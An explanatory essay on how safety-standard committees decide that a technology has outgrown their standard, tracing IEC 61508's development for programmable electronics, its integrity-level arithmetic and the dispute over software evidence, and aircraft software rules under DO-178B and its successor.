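# How engineering communities decide that a new technology has outgrown their safety standard

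## What a safety standard is and how it comes up for revision

A safety standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out what a maker must do, or show, before a product counts as acceptably safe. Engineers write standards around existing technology and leave some of their assumptions about it unstated. For example, when an operator opens the hinged guard on a power press, a relay (an electrically operated switch) loses its current, its contacts spring apart and the press stops. Engineers know that relays fail when the coil burns out, a wire breaks or the contacts weld shut. A burnt coil or a broken wire stops the press anyway, and a second relay in series stops it if the first relay's contacts weld shut. So a standard for press guards can require the maker to check each of these faults and show that no single one leaves the press running with the guard open. Engineers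 don't write down the assumption that the list of faults is short and complete, because it is more or less true for relays.

When a small computer replaces the relays, the clause remains in the standard, but there is no longer a complete list of the ways the equipment can fail. Some failures come from the computer's program and have nothing to do with worn parts. Since about 1980, engineers in several industries have had to decide when a change like this means that the standard itself must change. The products range from factory controllers and aircraft software to lithium-ion batteries, driverless cars and the most capable AI models.

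### The committees and their votes

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. In aviation, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe bring together manufacturers, airlines and authorities, and often publish the same text under two numbers. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, testing electrical goods for fire insurers, and its standards now come from panels that include manufacturers, users and regulators.

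None of these standards bodies is a government. *Engineering Rules*, a 2019 history of standard setting by JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, traces the arrangement to engineers of the late nineteenth century. They believed that a committee balanced between producers, users and independent experts would write better technical rules than a legislature would, and that industry would adopt the rules willingly because of how the committee had reached them. The committees developed their own norms, including that members should argue as engineers and not for their employers' interests, though how well they keep to this varies. The book also describes how computer firms began setting up their own consortia in the late 1980s, largely because the older bodies moved too slowly for them.

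The joint rulebook *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection counts as sustained opposition, and even then it is "not akin to a right to veto". They must try in good faith to resolve it, and may then record it and carry on. An engineer who thinks a standard no longer fits a technology can therefore get a hearing but cannot block the committee. A lone engineer also cannot formally propose a new standard. Only national bodies, committees and their secretariats, certain outside organisations with liaison status, and the management of ISO and the IEC can do that.

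Countries then vote on the draft. It passes the main vote, called the enquiry, if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have signed up for active work on the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments. When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is the harder condition to meet. With 20 votes, a result of 14 to 6 meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because 30 per cent are against, while 15 to 5 passes. Just over a quarter of the voting countries can therefore hold up a revision if they give technical reasons.

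Under the ISO/IEC rules, a proposal for a new standard normally goes to a 12-week ballot, the committee draft circulates for at least 8 weeks, the enquiry takes 12 and the final vote takes 6. These periods total 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer the comments, every one of which must get a response. The chair can shorten the first ballot to 8 weeks and skip the committee draft, and a draft that needs no technical change after the enquiry goes straight to publication. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage in 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. This limit applies only once a project exists. The revision lag, meaning the time from the first documented concern about a standard to publication of its replacement or amendment, also includes the years people spend arguing over whether to start a project.

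### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A standard is binding only when a regulator, a contract or a court gives it force. Aviation has the clearest way of doing this. The law sets a broad goal, such as the American requirement that a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft be extremely improbable. The Federal Aviation Administration then announces, in an advisory circular, that it will accept work done to a named RTCA document as one way of meeting the goal. Both it and the European regulator call this an acceptable means of compliance. A manufacturer may propose another way, but must then persuade the regulator from scratch while an aircraft programme waits, so the document has much of the force of a rule even though it is optional. If a design has a novel feature that the general rules do not cover, the regulator can write a special condition for that design alone.

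European product law works similarly. A machine built to a standard that the European Commission has listed for the purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Many of these European standards are copies of ISO ones, and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) does not review the copies itself. According to CEN's *Review of European Standards*, if ISO confirms its standard, the European version counts as confirmed too. An ISO committee's decision to keep an old text can therefore affect how authorities across Europe judge a product. Recognition is also a separate step from revision, so a regulator may go on accepting the old edition after a committee has published a better one.

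### Random failure, systematic failure and integrity levels

A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will burn out, but they can test thousands of relays to find a failure rate, then use it to calculate how likely a system is to fail. If two independent channels each fail to act once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together about once in a million demands. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Two computers running the same faulty program will go wrong on the same input at the same moment, so the second computer gives no protection against that fault, however reliable its parts are.

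Data sheets can't list mistakes that nobody has found yet, so committees that deal with functional safety (the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job correctly) grade the work as well as the product. Each grade, called an integrity level, sets how rigorous the safety work must be, according to how much harm a failure could do. For hardware, a higher level usually brings a lower permitted failure rate. For software, it brings more reviews and stricter tests, and often more distance between the people who write the program and the people who check it. At the highest levels, the permitted failure rates are too low to measure directly. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single unit would take some 114,000 years to run that long. Committees therefore use the grade in place of a measurement,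 on the assumption that more rigorous work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes. That is plausible for programs that people write line by line from a specification, but it is still an assumption about the technology, as the list of relay faults was.

### The routine ways a standard changes

Some revisions follow scheduled reviews. ISO has reviewed its standards every five years and the IEC every 3 to 12 years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). Both arrangements are being replaced. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single rulebook for both bodies would take effect on 5 October 2026, and that "stability dates" would replace its systematic reviews from 1 May 2027. A stability date is the end of the period in which users can expect the text to stay unchanged. For a first edition, it is at most five years away. Each time the committee confirms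 the standard, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, so a standard confirmed at year five may need no further review until year 17. Ziosi and colleagues already considered the existing pace of updates too slow for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

A committee may also open a revision at any time, so scheduled reviews are a backstop. Reviewers should consider, among other things, whether a document has become outdated, but the rules include no test for this.

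The routes open to a committee differ a good deal in reach. The table gives the main ones under the new ISO/IEC rules.

| Route | What it can change | Who must agree | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Nothing; it explains the existing text | The group that maintains the standard | Answer due four weeks after the group accepts the request |
| Correction | An error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use | Central office, in consultation with the committee's secretariat | Not available for text that has merely gone out of date |
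| Amendment | Part of the text; the rest is closed to comment | Committee decision, then votes by country | Two at most; a third means a new edition |
| Revision | The whole text | Committee decision, then votes by country; two-thirds to widen the scope | 36 months to reach approval, plus up to 12 |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Adds a provisional document | Simple majority of participating members who vote | Six-year life; no conflict with an existing International Standard |
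| New standard | Covers a subject of its own | Two-thirds to begin, then votes by country | 36 months to reach approval, plus up to 12 |

Clarifications replace what the IEC called interpretation sheets, according to ISO, and they may not add or change a requirement. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is the fast route for urgent market needs, with only one compulsory ballot, which lasts eight weeks. A PAS may not conflict with an existing standard, so a committee can use one to fill a gap in the old standard but not to overrule it where it has become wrong.

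Aviation committees have also relied on supplements, which are separate documents that add to or change a core standard for one technology and leave the core in place. Manufacturers whose products still suit the core standard have nothing to relearn, which makes agreement easier.

### Four ways in which a standard stops fitting

Which route makes sense depends on what has gone wrong, and the press guard with its new computer can illustrate the possibilities.

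The standard's wording may have become ambiguous. If the standard says that no fault in a single component may keep the press running, the component could be the chip, the program, or one line of the program, and two competent assessors can disagree while both following the wording. In other cases the maker understands the requirement but cannot produce the evidence, as when the standard requires a test of every failure mode and nobody can list all the failure modes of a computer.

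The maker can also produce the evidence and learn little from it. Suppose the maker installs two identical computers and shows that the guard still works when either one fails. This satisfies the single-fault clause, yet one programming mistake would disable both computers at once. Lastly, the hazard may lie outside the standard's scope. The maker might replace the guard with a camera that watches the danger zone, and the camera might fail to detect a person in dark clothing. A standard that covers only malfunctions has no clause for this, because no part has broken and the program runs as intended.

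Some of these misfits are easier to notice than others. Ambiguity and missing evidence become obvious as soon as somebody applies for approval, because the work stalls and people complain. When evidence has lost its meaning or the scope leaves out a hazard, the maker can still complete the forms and the assessor can still sign them, so the first sign of trouble may be an accident. The remedies also differ. A clarification may settle an ambiguity. If the old evidence is unobtainable, a committee has to accept another kind, perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A hazard outside the scope requires a wider scope or a new document. Starting work on a wider scope or a new standard takes a two-thirds vote, whereas starting a PAS takes only a simple majority.

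### Prediction and accident

Engineers can find a misfit that gives no warning in daily use either by predicting it or by suffering a failure. The historian Edward Constant, in a 1973 article and the 1980 book *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution*, used the term presumptive anomaly for a predicted failure of an established technology under future conditions. In the late 1920s, piston engines and propellers worked well and were still improving. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, where a propeller would lose much of its efficiency because its tips move faster than the aircraft. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany were among the few who began designing a different kind of engine, years before ordinary aircraft reached that limit.

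Predictions of this sort are open to dispute. *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, a technical paper in NASA's archive, describes a general tradition among aeronautical engineers of believing that propellers met a physical limit once their tips neared the speed of sound. The belief rested on an analogy with cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles around a ship's propeller. The paper then questions that belief on physical grounds. A committee that receives a presumptive anomaly is in much the same position, because it has to weigh an argument that may be good against a counter-argument, with no actual failure to examine.

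Bridge builders mostly learned from collapses that their methods no longer fit what they were building. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of famous bridge failures, including the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, the Quebec in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and found a common sequence. A type of bridge starts out with modest spans, and designers leave some physical effect out of their calculations because it is too small to matter. The type succeeds, and they make it longer and lighter until the neglected effect determines whether the bridge stands. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge had treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push, and a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the slender deck twisting until it tore apart. They had followed the accepted practice of their day, but their bridge was outside the range in which experience supported that practice,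 so a design could pass the usual calculations and still be unsafe.

Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely on failure, extended the study in *Design Paradigms* in 1994 and emphasized the timing of the collapses. With the box-girder bridges that fell in 1970 included, the collapses are roughly 30 years apart, about the time it takes for engineers who remember why a design had limits to retire. Five cases chosen because they were disasters are weak evidence for a cycle. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because the physics of each bridge supports it separately. The Tacoma Narrows collapse could have been predicted. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the one at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854. Accounts of these failures were in print, but the designers of the 1930s did not connect them with the decks they were drawing.

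## Programmable electronics in industry and IEC 61508

Refineries used computers to run their processes for many years before they trusted computers to protect people. According to *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), protection came from vents, relief valves and electrical trips made of relays. John Brazendale worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

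Engineers judged a relay trip as they judged the relays on a press guard. In a trip that stops a storage tank from overfilling, current through a float switch near the top holds a relay closed, which keeps the inlet pump running. When the liquid lifts the float, or a wire breaks, the relay opens and the pump stops. Only a few faults, such as a jammed float or welded contacts, would leave the pump running, and lifting the float by hand once a year would reveal them.

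A microprocessor can do the same job, but Brazendale explains that its failure modes are too numerous and unpredictable to list. A faulty output may also stick on as easily as off, so a fault no longer tends to stop the pump. Lifting the float shows only that the program responds correctly in that one situation. A controller with 32 on/off inputs has about 4.3 billion possible input combinations. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 50 days. If the program's response also depends on the previous combination, testing every pair at that rate would take more than 500 million years.

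The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011, written in the 1990s) adds two hardware problems. Chips from different production batches may behave slightly differently, and electrical interference can disrupt an unprotected computer.

Computers also had advantages for safety. A simple relay can't report that its contacts have welded, whereas a computer can check critical parts many times a day. Jones noted in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* that HSE encouraged the spread of computer control in process plants. Some engineers thought caution about programmable electronic systems, the general term for computer-based controls, was reducing safety. Fulton and Barrett argued in *P.E.S* that at smaller batch plants such systems could carry out the safety functions more effectively and reliably.

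### Warnings from the regulator

In 1981, HSE issued a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*. According to Brazendale, it explained how traditional approaches to industrial safety would have to change for computer-controlled plant and machinery. This was closer to identifying one of Constant's presumptive anomalies than to reporting a disaster. *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017), a personal history by an engineer who worked on the guidance, also starts about 35 years earlier, with concerns about using programmable electronics for safety functions.

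Full guidance took another six years, until HSE published its guidelines in 1987. HSE had consulted widely on three draft documents in August 1984, according to Bell's *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (1986). When an MP asked that December what the Factory Inspectorate had concluded from its study of robotics and microprocessor controls, the minister answered that the study was still going on (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 December 1984 vol 70 cc111-2W*, 1984).

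Much of the early evidence came from looking at how companies were installing computers. The ILO Encyclopaedia article lists poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for checking software, bad workmanship, and documents that did not match what was in the plant. It also mentions justified doubts about the competence of the people doing the work. The list has no counts, so we can't tell from it how common each failing was, but nearly every item concerns people's work rather than the electronics. Evidence from accidents followed. About three and a half years after the guidelines came out, Jones's *Computers in Chemical Plant* reported on HSE studies of accidents and incidents involving computer control.

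The 1987 guidelines also contained the idea that later became the integrity level. Bishop (2005) explains in *SILs and Software* that HSE expected programmable systems to contain design faults, mainly in software, and thought nobody could assign probabilities to such faults. The guidelines therefore used a "level of safety integrity" in place of a probability.

Other countries were working on the same problem. In 1990 a German committee published DIN V VDE 0801, a draft standard on computers in safety systems, and the testing organisation TÜV used the draft to certify programmable controllers. In the United States, the Instrument Society of America wrote a standard for the process industries, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety issued guidelines in 1993. Brazendale saw these texts converging, although the American standard put less emphasis on safety management.

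### From software to the whole system

Two IEC working groups took up the subject, one for software and one for systems. One early text dealt with software alone. *An overview of IEC draft standard* (Bell and Smith, 1990) describes the systems draft, which already had integrity levels and a safety life cycle. By the mid-1990s the groups were working on a single draft, IEC 1508, in which software was the third of seven parts. The IEC later added 60,000 to its standard numbers, so IEC 1508 became IEC 61508. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) reports that worries about programmable systems, and software in particular, had started the work, but by then the draft also covered relays.

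Wilson and Black recount an accident at a batch chemical plant that illustrates why software was too narrow a subject. The specification said that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. It also said that the computer should increase the flow of cooling water just after the catalyst went into the reactor. A fault occurred at exactly that moment. The computer left the water at its old setting, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air. The company had carried out a hazard analysis beforehand. The program followed its specification, so it would have passed a test against that specification, and more careful programming would not have prevented the accident.

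At another plant, a gas valve opened unexpectedly and a vent line burst. Investigators found that an interface card lacked one earth connection, so it responded to commands meant for a different card. The fault had been there since the control system went into service six years earlier, but it had no effect until a particular combination of plant conditions arose. Brazendale blames inadequate inspection before delivery and a design that relied on a single bit.

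The committee used the life cycle to address mistakes like these. It begins with the concept for the plant and a hazard and risk analysis. The team then writes the safety requirements, divides them among the protective systems, and designs, installs and checks each system. Operation, maintenance, modification and dismantling follow. The output of each phase is the input to the next, and anyone who modifies the system must go back to the appropriate phase and redo the work from there.

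Some countries objected that safety management was outside the working group's remit. Others thought the draft could let instrument engineers tell other engineers how to do their jobs, since it also covered relief valves and other non-electrical protection. Wilson and Black say most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk and different relationships with their regulators, industries had different practices, and owners feared that existing plants might have to meet the new rules. The group usually settled these disputes by choosing wording that allowed several ways of meeting a requirement, or by putting the alternatives in an annex.

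In July 1995 the IEC was about to send all seven parts to its national committees. Brazendale expected it to publish four in late 1996 and the other three in late 1997, but it published the first four in 1998 and the rest in 2000. The revision lag, counted from HSE's booklet, was 17 years for the first parts and 19 for the complete standard. Adoption took a little longer. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that IEC 61508 had only that year replaced the 1987 guidelines as the basis of HSE's advice on design. Committees in other industries based their own standards on it, including ISO 26262 for cars.

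### What 34 incidents could show

The best-known numbers supporting the life cycle come from *Out of control* (2003), an HSE booklet of case studies. It classifies each of 34 control-system incidents by the phase of work in which its primary cause arose. The analysis is unchanged from the first edition (1995).

| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
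| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

In 22 of the 34 cases, or 65 per cent, the cause was present before the plant began normal operation. Only five cases fall under design and implementation, the phase that includes writing the program, so a standard on programming alone would not have addressed most of the causes.

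HSE chose the incidents for teaching, and says the booklet is meant to raise awareness through cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the booklet describes some incidents in detail and summarises a further 22. Incidents chosen for teaching are likely to involve a clear human mistake, because a failure that nobody could explain makes a poor lesson. The selection may therefore exaggerate the share of specification errors.

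The sample is also small, and Brazendale acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share of specification errors could plausibly lie between about 29 and 61 per cent. The order of the smaller categories is even less certain, because changes after commissioning account for only two more incidents than design. Brazendale's stronger argument was that other studies had also traced most software faults to the specification. The incidents show that serious failures can begin in every phase, which justifies covering them all, but they can't show how much effort each phase deserves.

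The life cycle was already in the draft that Bell and Smith described in 1990, five years before HSE's booklet, so the published figures can only have supported a decision that the committee had largely made. A later trade history, exida's *functional safety evolution*, nevertheless credits HSE's accident studies with promoting the life cycle. HSE wanted more data, and *learning from incidents* (2002) describes plans for a successor to the booklet covering more incidents, but the edition published a year later still relied on the original 34.

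### The arithmetic of an integrity level

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical target. For equipment that has to act once a year or less, such as the overfill trip, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed. For equipment that acts more often or runs continuously, the target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour, as HSE's *Control systems* explains.

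| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 per 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 per million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 per 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 per 100 million hours |

Suppose that the trip's hardware suffers one dangerous failure per million hours, that nothing reveals the failure when it happens, and that an engineer tests the trip once a year. Just after a test, the chance that the trip has already failed is close to zero. By the end of the year, 8,760 hours later, it has risen to about 0.0088. The average over the year is half of that:

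0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

The trip would therefore fail on about one demand in 230, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing it every month would cut the average probability of failure to about 0.00037, in the SIL 3 range. A computer whose self-checks found 90 per cent of dangerous failures almost at once would do nearly as well with a yearly test, because only a tenth of the failures would stay hidden until then. Tables in the 1995 draft allowed longer test intervals for systems with self-checks. A pair of programmable units without them needed a manual test every two months to reach SIL 2, but a pair with thorough self-checks could go 36 months between tests.

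Adding a second trip lowers the calculated chance of failure further, but how much depends on how often both trips fail from the same cause. With yearly tests, the average chance that two fully independent trips have both failed is about 0.000026, which is in the SIL 4 range. If 5 per cent of failures affect both trips together, perhaps because they share a power supply or a badly trained maintenance crew, those shared failures contribute about 0.00022. The pair then reaches only SIL 3, and almost all the remaining risk comes from shared failures, whose percentage is hard to measure. Wilson and Black found that pessimistic assumptions about shared failures could dominate a calculation so much that further improvements to the equipment seemed pointless.

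Brazendale warned of the "numbers game", and the draft put limits on it. For SIL 3 or 4, the draft required, in addition to a calculation, components with a long record in similar systems and environments and failure data from that use. It also distinguished components with predictable failure modes and good data from those without, such as microprocessors. At SIL 2, the predictable kind needed only periodic tests, but a system of microprocessors with poor self-checks also had to keep working after any single fault. The committee thus kept the old relay method where its assumptions still held and added requirements elsewhere.

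### Prescribed methods in place of a failure rate

The trip calculation works for random hardware failures. Software has only systematic failures, which depend on the inputs it receives, so the same program might run for decades at one plant and fail within a week at another.

Inputs do arrive unpredictably, so a statistician can still estimate how often a given program will fail at a given plant. The estimate applies only to that program at that plant, and a change to the program or to the way the plant operates can invalidate it. As a rule of thumb, to be 95 per cent confident that a program meets a given failure rate, an engineer needs a failure-free run about three times as long as the average interval between failures at that rate. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 demands would take about 300 realistic tests without a failure, which is feasible for a trip. A program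 in continuous use would need about 34 years without a dangerous failure to support even the SIL 1 limit, and 34,000 years to support the limit for SIL 4.

The IEC groups therefore listed development methods and graded them by level. The 1995 draft included these entries for software design.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
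| Semi-formal methods | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Modular design | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Design and coding standards | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The draft graded the final check of the software in the same way. An independent person could do the check at SIL 1, but the draft called for an independent organisation at SIL 4. Developers could depart from these recommendations if they recorded their reasons and justified them to the assessor.

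### The dispute over evidence

Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, software researchers at City University in London, looked at more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any of them was effective. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (1998), they were more troubled that committees had written the standards in a way that made it impossible to tell whether they worked.

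Fenton and Neil compared software standards with the British standard for pushchairs. All 28 of its requirements concern the pushchair itself, and an assessor can check each one objectively. In the British defence standard for safety-critical software, 88 of 115 requirements concern the development process, and none sets a test of how the finished software behaves in use. Draft IEC 1508 had a similar balance. One clause required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", which two assessors could easily judge differently. Fenton and Neil still considered the draft more objective than most software standards, and they did not dispute that safety standards are valuable.

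Critics mainly objected that the draft presented predictions as rules. A committee has a reason to recommend a method for SIL 3 only if it believes that the method makes a SIL 3 failure rate more likely. The draft included neither an estimate of how much more likely nor the evidence for that belief. An assessor still had to judge whether the software would meet its target, with no guidance in the draft on how to combine the evidence.

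In 2001, John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York asked why there was still no consensus on software safety, and argued for an approach based on evidence about the software itself. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly noted that developers defended their software mainly by citing the standard they had followed. Some critics added that developers should use the methods that do reduce defects at every safety integrity level, because those methods also save money.

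Peter Bishop, a software reliability specialist, set out what it would take to link methods to failure rates. According to a theory by Bishop and a colleague, if a program contains N faults, and developers test it for T hours under realistic conditions and fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, its failure rate afterwards is no more than N / (2.718 × T). With 10,000 hours of testing, this guarantees the SIL 1 rate only if the program has on average no more than 0.27 dangerous faults, so it must be more likely than not to have none. SIL 4 allows an average of 0.0003. The same methods can't deliver the same failure rate for programs of very different sizes. At three faults per thousand lines, which good commercial developers can achieve, a program of a thousand lines has three faults and a program of a million lines has 3,000.

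Bishop then applied the theory to a real project that had followed SIL 1 methods. The program had 200,000 lines, and its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Trends in the data suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula predicted a dangerous failure at worst every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. Bishop estimated that the true figure could be about ten times better than the worst case, which would still be well below the requirement. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, but that is too short a period to show whether it met the SIL 1 requirement. This was only one project, though Bishop considered its data fairly typical of SIL 1 work. The plant was acceptably safe because it had other protection, so following the listed methods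 had not by itself achieved the SIL 1 failure rate.

Defenders of the standard argue first that there was no alternative. The ILO Encyclopaedia article says that no method of calculating software failure probabilities had won wide acceptance, so assurance had to rest on how people designed and maintained the software. Brazendale added that testing at the end can't find a mistake in the specification, because the tests are based on it. Even Bishop thought the steep increase in rigour was partly justified, since each higher level allows only a tenth as many dangerous faults.

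These replies justify prescribing good methods, since a developer who uses none of them has no better way to show that the software is safe. But they don't justify claiming a failure rate merely because a developer used the listed techniques, which Bishop called an abuse of the standard.

### The 2010 edition

The committee was already revising the standard when Bell described the issues under discussion in *Introduction to IEC 61508* (2005). The IEC published the second edition in 2010. According to *Comparing Certification under IEC 61508 1st Edition and 2nd Edition*, by the certification company exida, the second edition clarified common interpretations and added refinements but left the fundamental concepts and requirements unchanged.

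The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gave real-world data a larger role in assessing hardware. The first edition limited the safety level a maker could claim, based on the share of failures that were harmless or that self-checks would catch. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* describes a second route, which drops this limit if the system has enough redundancy and users have supplied adequate failure data. The new edition also addressed hazards from malicious and unauthorised actions.

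For software, the 2010 edition used a separate grade called systematic capability, which has no associated failure probability. A component with a grade of 3 is suitable for a safety function at SIL 3 as far as design mistakes are concerned. Bishop had asked in 2005 for separate terms for the safety function and its software, and for a better reason for choosing particular methods at each level. The new grade met most of the first request. Developers still earned it mainly by using the listed techniques, without evidence that those techniques achieve a given level of safety.

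## Aircraft software: from DO-178B to DO-178C

Aviation's committees avoided one of the problems with IEC 61508 because they never attached a failure rate to software. The numerical targets apply to the aircraft and its systems. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the best-known target could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and regulators expect none of these failures in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

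No test could run that long, so DO-178B, which RTCA and EUROCAE published in December 1992, instead sets up to 66 objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. Brosgol and Comar (2010), two engineers at the toolmaker AdaCore, quote Rushby's summary of the approach in their talk *DO-178C*: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried."

How much the standard requires of developers depends on the worst that could happen if the software malfunctioned. The engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft make that judgment and assign the software a level from A, the strictest, to E. Level E software can't affect safety, so it has no objectives to meet. At the stricter levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work.

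| Level | Worst effect of misbehaving software | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Parts of the code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aircraft can't continue flying and land safely | 66 | 25 | Statements, decisions and the conditions within decisions |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 65 | 14 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | 57 | 2 | Statements |
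| D | Some inconvenience | 28 | 2 | No requirement |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which reveals missing functions. For levels A to C, they must also be able to trace the code back to a requirement, which reveals functions that no requirement calls for.

The last column of the table concerns structural coverage, which measures which parts of the code are exercised by tests written from the requirements. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. A single test with the aircraft low and its wheels up runs every statement. Decision coverage also needs a test in which the warning stays silent, and an engineer might choose one with the aircraft high and its wheels down. But both tests would pass even if the programmer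 had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here, including one with the aircraft low and its wheels down, which the mistaken program would fail. A decision with 10 conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

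### Complaints about cost and meaning

By the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had received many complaints that software approval cost too much and took too long. It asked an independent team from NASA, two universities and two consultancies to investigate. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that participants in the team's first public workshop in 1998 raised more than 200 concerns, which the team grouped into 14 issues. One was that DO-178B left too little room for innovation. After a second workshop ranked the issues and the FAA gave its advice, the team chose to study six others instead, including inconsistent decisions by FAA offices and doubts about the value of particular activities.

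Three hundred people answered the team's survey. About 52 per cent disagreed that there was enough information for interpreting DO-178B, although most had no such complaint about the approval process in general. Among respondents who worked on Level A software, nearly three-quarters called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. About half thought it at least somewhat valuable, and the rest thought it had marginal value or none. Most said that it rarely or never found errors, but 21 people said it had found safety-critical ones.

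The answers about "derived requirements" were more worrying. These are features that developers add during design and can't trace to any higher requirement, such as a filter that smooths a sensor's readings but delays them slightly. DO-178B required developers to identify such features and have them assessed for their effect on the whole system's safety. Only 9 per cent of respondents did exactly that. Another 40 per cent attached them to a loosely related requirement, and 14.5 per cent did not identify them at all. Yet 22.6 per cent of all respondents knew of a derived requirement that had led to a safety-related change in a system's design.

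The team surveyed only American companies and could not draw a random sample, because nobody had a list of the people who worked under DO-178B. Respondents whose employers paid for compliance also had a reason to complain, so their support for parts of the standard is more persuasive than their complaints. 87 per cent considered the traceability requirements valuable, and almost two-thirds said they would have done as much tracing, or nearly as much, without them.

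The main problem at this point was ambiguity, but the team also warned that the FAA was falling behind software technology and delaying the use of tools and methods that could save money.

### Clarifications and a handbook

Committees and regulators tried for years to manage without a new edition. RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-248B, which contained 12 corrections, 76 frequently asked questions and 15 discussion papers. The document could explain DO-178B but not add to it. The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators from several countries, issued position papers on points that kept causing trouble. When an aircraft programme raised a new question, the FAA wrote an issue paper for that programme, and European regulators wrote a similar document called a certification review item.

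Each of these could settle an immediate question faster than a revision could. But together they left developers with one standard and several layers of commentary, some of which had never been through a consensus committee. An agreement about one aircraft also didn't guarantee the next applicant the same treatment. Adams (2012) recalls in *DO-178C* that developers then used many new tools without any agreed way to decide how much credit a tool should earn towards approval.

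Object-oriented programming strained the arrangement further. It groups data with the operations that work on them. A programmer may define a class called "altitude sensor" and subclasses for different models of sensor, each with its own version of an operation. The program selects the version while it is running, according to the object involved. Leanna Rierson, who worked on software policy at the FAA, pointed out in *Object-Oriented Technology (OOT) in Civil Aviation Projects* that DO-178B predated the widespread use of this technology. Manufacturers of airborne software were by then considering it.

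The FAA and NASA asked engineers to submit technical concerns to a shared list, and held public workshops in 2002 and 2003 to debate them. FAA's *Object Oriented Technology in Aviation Workshop2* (2003) gave public notice of the second, planned for that March. The workshops and list led to FAA's *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004). Its January draft carried a warning that it was neither FAA policy nor guidance, and should be used only as one input to decisions about a particular project. The FAA followed the handbook with a training course, *Using the Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA) Handbook* (2005).

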